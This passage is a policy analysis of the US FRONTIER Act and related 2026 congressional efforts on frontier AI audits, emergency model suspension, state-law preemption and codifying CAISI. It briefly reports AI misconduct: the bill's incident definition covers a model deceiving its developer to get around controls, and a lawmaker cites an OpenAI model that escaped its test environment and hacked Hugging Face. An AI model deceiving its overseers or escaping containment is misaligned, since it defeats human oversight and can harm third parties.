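The bill has three tiers of developer. Any company that has trained or started training a frontier model would have to publish a report with each new model and report serious incidents. The June draft exempted companies with less than $50 million in revenue from both duties, but the new bill doesn't.

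A developer in the middle tier has over $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. It would also have to publish a safety framework and hire an outside firm for a yearly audit. The audit would check whether the developer followed its framework, while an IVO would also judge whether the framework was good enough. The firm would not need a license, but neither it nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other, and the firm's pay could not depend on the results.

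The June draft would have required an IVO for a company that has trained a frontier model, earns $600 million a year and has spent $3 billion on AI in three years. The FRONTIER Act would put the same company in the middle tier, because its three-year revenue is $1.8 billion, and would not require anyone outside the company to judge whether its framework was adequate.

Counting spending should catch some companies that build powerful models before they have many customers. But a company has to exceed both figures to reach a higher tier, so one that spent $5 billion on training and sold almost nothing would not need a framework.

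Several changes fix problems in the June draft:

- Catastrophic risk now includes helping someone develop a cyber weapon, so it covers hackers who use a model as a tool. But the harm must now come from a single incident.
- A failure of a developer's safeguards no longer counts as a critical safety incident by itself, so developers would not have to report every jailbreak. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls does count if this materially increases catastrophic risk.
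- Developers in the upper two tiers would have to send the under secretary a summary of the risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months.
- An IVO would not lose its license over a dangerous model if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make.
- The deadline for hiring an IVO would be a year after the under secretary licensed the first one with room for a client, so no company would have to hire an auditor that didn't exist.

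The last change would also delay the system's start. If the under secretary licensed the first IVO nine months after enactment, companies would have until month 21 to hire one, and the first reports might not arrive until month 27. Under the June draft, the rules would have expired only nine months later.

The bill still has some faults. Its definition of an affiliate covers only companies that control each other through an intermediary. Developers would report the most urgent incidents to law enforcement, but the bill doesn't clearly require them to tell the under secretary too. It also has no whistleblower protections, although the contents page of Obernolte and Trahan's June draft lists them alongside the audits.

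The computing threshold is a bigger problem. Most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models fall below it. The under secretary could raise the threshold but not lower it, so only Congress could bring those models under the bill.

### The power to stop a model

Unlike the June draft, the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". An IVO that discovered such a risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the secretary.

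The secretary could start with a provisional order based on a preliminary judgment. The developer would get a warning and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the secretary decided there was no time. After receiving the order, the developer would have 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary would have 30 days from that request to decide. The provisional order would last at most 45 days. If both the developer and the secretary used all their time, the secretary would have five days left to issue a final order.

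A final order would last 90 days. The secretary could renew it repeatedly but would have to make a new finding each time. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

The developer could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. Until the secretary issued one, courts could hear only constitutional claims, so a company might have to keep a model offline for over six weeks without ordinary court review. That wait may be acceptable if the model is about to help someone release a pathogen, but the bill's definition of "imminent" covers any "present or impending catastrophic risk". A model that could someday contribute to a disaster arguably presents a risk already, so a secretary could use the definition to punish a company the administration disliked.

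The bill would partly offset that danger by making these orders the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This limit might have applied to the government's June ban on foreign nationals using Anthropic's newest models. But officials could avoid the procedure by giving a different reason for a restriction, such as espionage.

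CAISI would be most useful here, where it could supply methods for judging such a risk. If the secretary had published any such methods, the department would have to apply them before making a final finding. But the secretary would not have to publish any, or ask CAISI for help. The secretary would have to consult the under secretary but could ignore the advice.

An order would also do little about an open-weight model that people had already downloaded. It would bind the developer and anyone who knowingly acted with the developer, but not unconnected people running their own copies.

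### A narrower limit on state laws

Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how developers manage it, and incident reporting. States could still protect children from AI, regulate how people use it, and enforce general laws that don't target AI developers. This is close to the narrower ban that Bullock suggested in response to the June draft.

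State laws protecting children who use chatbots would be much safer from preemption than under the draft. California's AB 2013, which requires summaries of training data, would probably survive too, because it isn't about catastrophic risk.

The wording could still cause disputes, including over the word "new". Trahan's office says the section targets laws such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. But California could argue that SB 53's obligations are not new because they were in force before the federal law. If a court agreed, companies would have to follow both laws.

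The part on incident reporting is also broader than the others because it covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", whether or not the model is a frontier model. A state might therefore be unable to require incident reports from the developer of a small medical model, even though the federal duty would not apply to that developer.

In early September, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which requires a state agency to designate its own independent verification organizations to assess frontier models, according to LaCasse in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Section 9 would probably block any requirement that developers submit to those assessments.

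Neither the limit on state laws nor the federal audits would expire, so states would not lose their powers in exchange for rules that might soon expire.

### What happened to the rest of the June draft

Obernolte and Trahan appear never to have introduced the full Great American AI Act, although Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026) had said formal introduction would follow the comments. Obernolte's office called the FRONTIER Act part of the broader "framework", which suggests that the name had come to refer to a collection of bills.

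The FRONTIER Act covers only Title I's provisions on audits, reports and state laws. It leaves out the workforce grants, the disclosure of AI-related layoffs, the extension of the cyber threat law and the research programs. Members could pass some of these through other bills, but they were no longer part of the sponsors' most contentious trade.

Splitting the plan gave the CAISI provisions a better chance of passing without a fight over preemption. But it also removed some of the pressure to write the center into law, because Congress could now regulate frontier developers and leave CAISI as it was.

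Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, said he had supported the June draft so that the sponsors could develop a better bill. "That process worked," he said. Suhas Subramanyam called the FRONTIER Act "not perfect" but wanted a bill that could pass before the Congress ended. The House sent the act to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee. On September 9 it was still pending in Energy and Commerce, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*.

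### Pressure on Congress in September

The week the sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican and cosponsor, said that one of the country's most advanced AI systems had escaped its developer's test environment. She was apparently referring to the OpenAI model that hacked Hugging Face. Houchin said such incidents "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". The bill would only partly achieve that, because OpenAI would have to report a similar loss of control to the government within 72 hours, but in confidence. The under secretary's yearly reports to Congress and the president would not name the companies.

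A week later, Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, said she and Majority Leader John Thune would advance a bill on AI risks "immediately" after the August recess (Whitford, 2026, *US AI bill on horizon with Senate leader as cosponsor*). Thune's involvement mattered because the majority leader largely controls which bills reach the Senate floor.

The talks became more urgent in September, when the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and warned that the race to build self-improving models could end in human extinction. OpenAI was also urging congressional offices to pass safety legislation quickly. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that Senator Ted Cruz had joined Klobuchar and Thune. Gold's sources considered their bill the only viable option before 2027 and thought the senators might introduce it the following week.

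Cruz had opposed the 2024 bill to codify the AI Safety Institute, so his participation was a considerable change. But he described the new bill as dealing with catastrophic risks "involving biological or nuclear threats", while Klobuchar spoke more generally about guardrails for AI. A bill limited to biological and nuclear threats might not cover an incident like the one at Hugging Face.

Accounts of the draft came mostly from aides and lobbyists. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that the senators were considering a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The commerce secretary could ask a developer to prove that it was taking those steps. Federal courts would also have a role, according to Rozen's *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (2026). Stan's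 *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported that the negotiators also wanted a power to block unsafe models and override state AI laws.

A duty of care could be stronger than the FRONTIER Act's rules because it would apply directly to how safely a company behaves. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could reject the advice in a bad report from its IVO without being fined. But "reasonable steps" is vague when experts disagree about how to make a model safe, and courts might take years to settle what it means.

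The reports don't establish what the Senate bill would do with CAISI, because the negotiators had not published their text when Gold wrote about it. The secretary would need technical staff to judge a developer's proof, and CAISI would be an obvious choice because it is in the same department. But the bill could give the secretary these powers without writing the center into law.

The agreement soon weakened. On September 11, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described a dispute over how far the bill should go. Other members wanted different bills. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, pressed for a vote on their own bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders planned a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, and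 Representative Ro Khanna of California called for a new federal agency.

Ted Lieu renewed his call for a "kill switch", a requirement that developers be able to shut down their models. The FRONTIER Act would let the government order a shutdown in an emergency, but it would not make companies prove in advance that they could carry one out.

On September 16, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and other groups wrote to Thune and Minority Leader Chuck Schumer about "this summer's wave of multi-agent AI incidents". ARI (2026) asked for mandatory government standards, compulsory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further than federal law. The FRONTIER Act would meet much of the first two demands but not the third. The letter did not mention CAISI, which suggests that the debate had moved far from whether to make a testing center permanent.

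That same day, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the chance to act before the midterm elections had essentially gone. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by September 29 and that it was unclear whether the senators could even introduce a bill before the elections.

### Where codification stood in December

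Congress had not written CAISI into law by early December. The bills that bear on the center had reached these stages:

| Proposal | Latest known stage | Effect on CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Draft published June 4; apparently never introduced | Would codify the center for three years |
| H.R. 9363 | Committee approval on June 25; no later action listed on November 18 | Would codify it for five years |
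| FRONTIER Act | Pending in House committee on September 9 | None stated |
| Young and Cantwell's bill | Reintroduced in the Senate on February 26 | Would codify it with no end date |
| Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune's bill | Talks stalled by September 29 | Unknown |

H.R. 9363 was the furthest along. The American Institute of Physics, which tracks science legislation, listed no floor vote on it by November 18 in *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). The bill then had five Republican and two Democratic cosponsors, a few more than at its introduction.

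The bill appears to have no companion, or matching bill, in the Senate. Young and Cantwell's bill is the nearest equivalent, but it still includes the testing programs with national laboratories (Office of Sen. Young, 2026), so the two chambers would have to agree on those programs as well as the center's budget.

The House can pass bills with broad support under a quick procedure that limits debate and requires a two-thirds majority. A bill that won its committee vote 29 to 0 would be a good candidate, and Obernolte could use the same motion to raise the center's $20 million authorization. In the Senate, a single objection could still prevent quick passage.

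The annual defense bill was another possible route. Congress passes one almost every year, so members often add unrelated measures to it, as they did with the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which H.R. 9363 would amend. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version for fiscal 2027, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). There is no clear public sign that anyone tried to add CAISI to either version, though negotiators can insert provisions late.

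A year-end spending bill could also write CAISI into law. If the bill only gave CAISI more money, the center would be larger, but its existence would still depend on the commerce secretary.

### What changes in January 2027

All these bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless they become law first. Members can reintroduce H.R. 9363 with the same text, but it will get a new number and need another committee vote. The earlier 29 to 0 vote will still be useful evidence of support, though it won't bind the new committee.

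Democrats won both chambers in November and will control the committees and most of the floor schedule. The senior Democrat on a House committee usually becomes chair when the party takes the majority, so Zoe Lofgren would probably lead the Science Committee. She supported H.R. 9363 and wanted more money for the center. Brian Babin, the outgoing Republican chair, also supported the bill, which suggests that codifying the center does not depend on which party leads the committee.

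Obernolte's subcommittee will also have a Democratic chair. Any Republican who takes up his plan will need Democrats to schedule the hearings and votes. Democrats will have less reason to accept broad limits on state laws in exchange for writing the center into law, because they can bring a bill for the center to a vote themselves.

Democrats will still need Republican votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Transformer, November 2026) judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely but would still need President Trump's signature. Smith (2026) expects in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that state AI laws will continue to differ, though the new Congress could produce a federal standard and tougher oversight.

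A bill like H.R. 9363 might therefore pass before a broader deal on AI developers. It would make CAISI harder to close and would not require Trump to accept new regulation. But Democrats might hold it back to include it in a larger package, as Obernolte did when he combined the center with preemption.

The new majority can also examine CAISI before passing any law. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects hearings and subpoenas on AI. House committees could use them to find out why the center stopped publishing evaluations after July and whether the White House has influenced its work.
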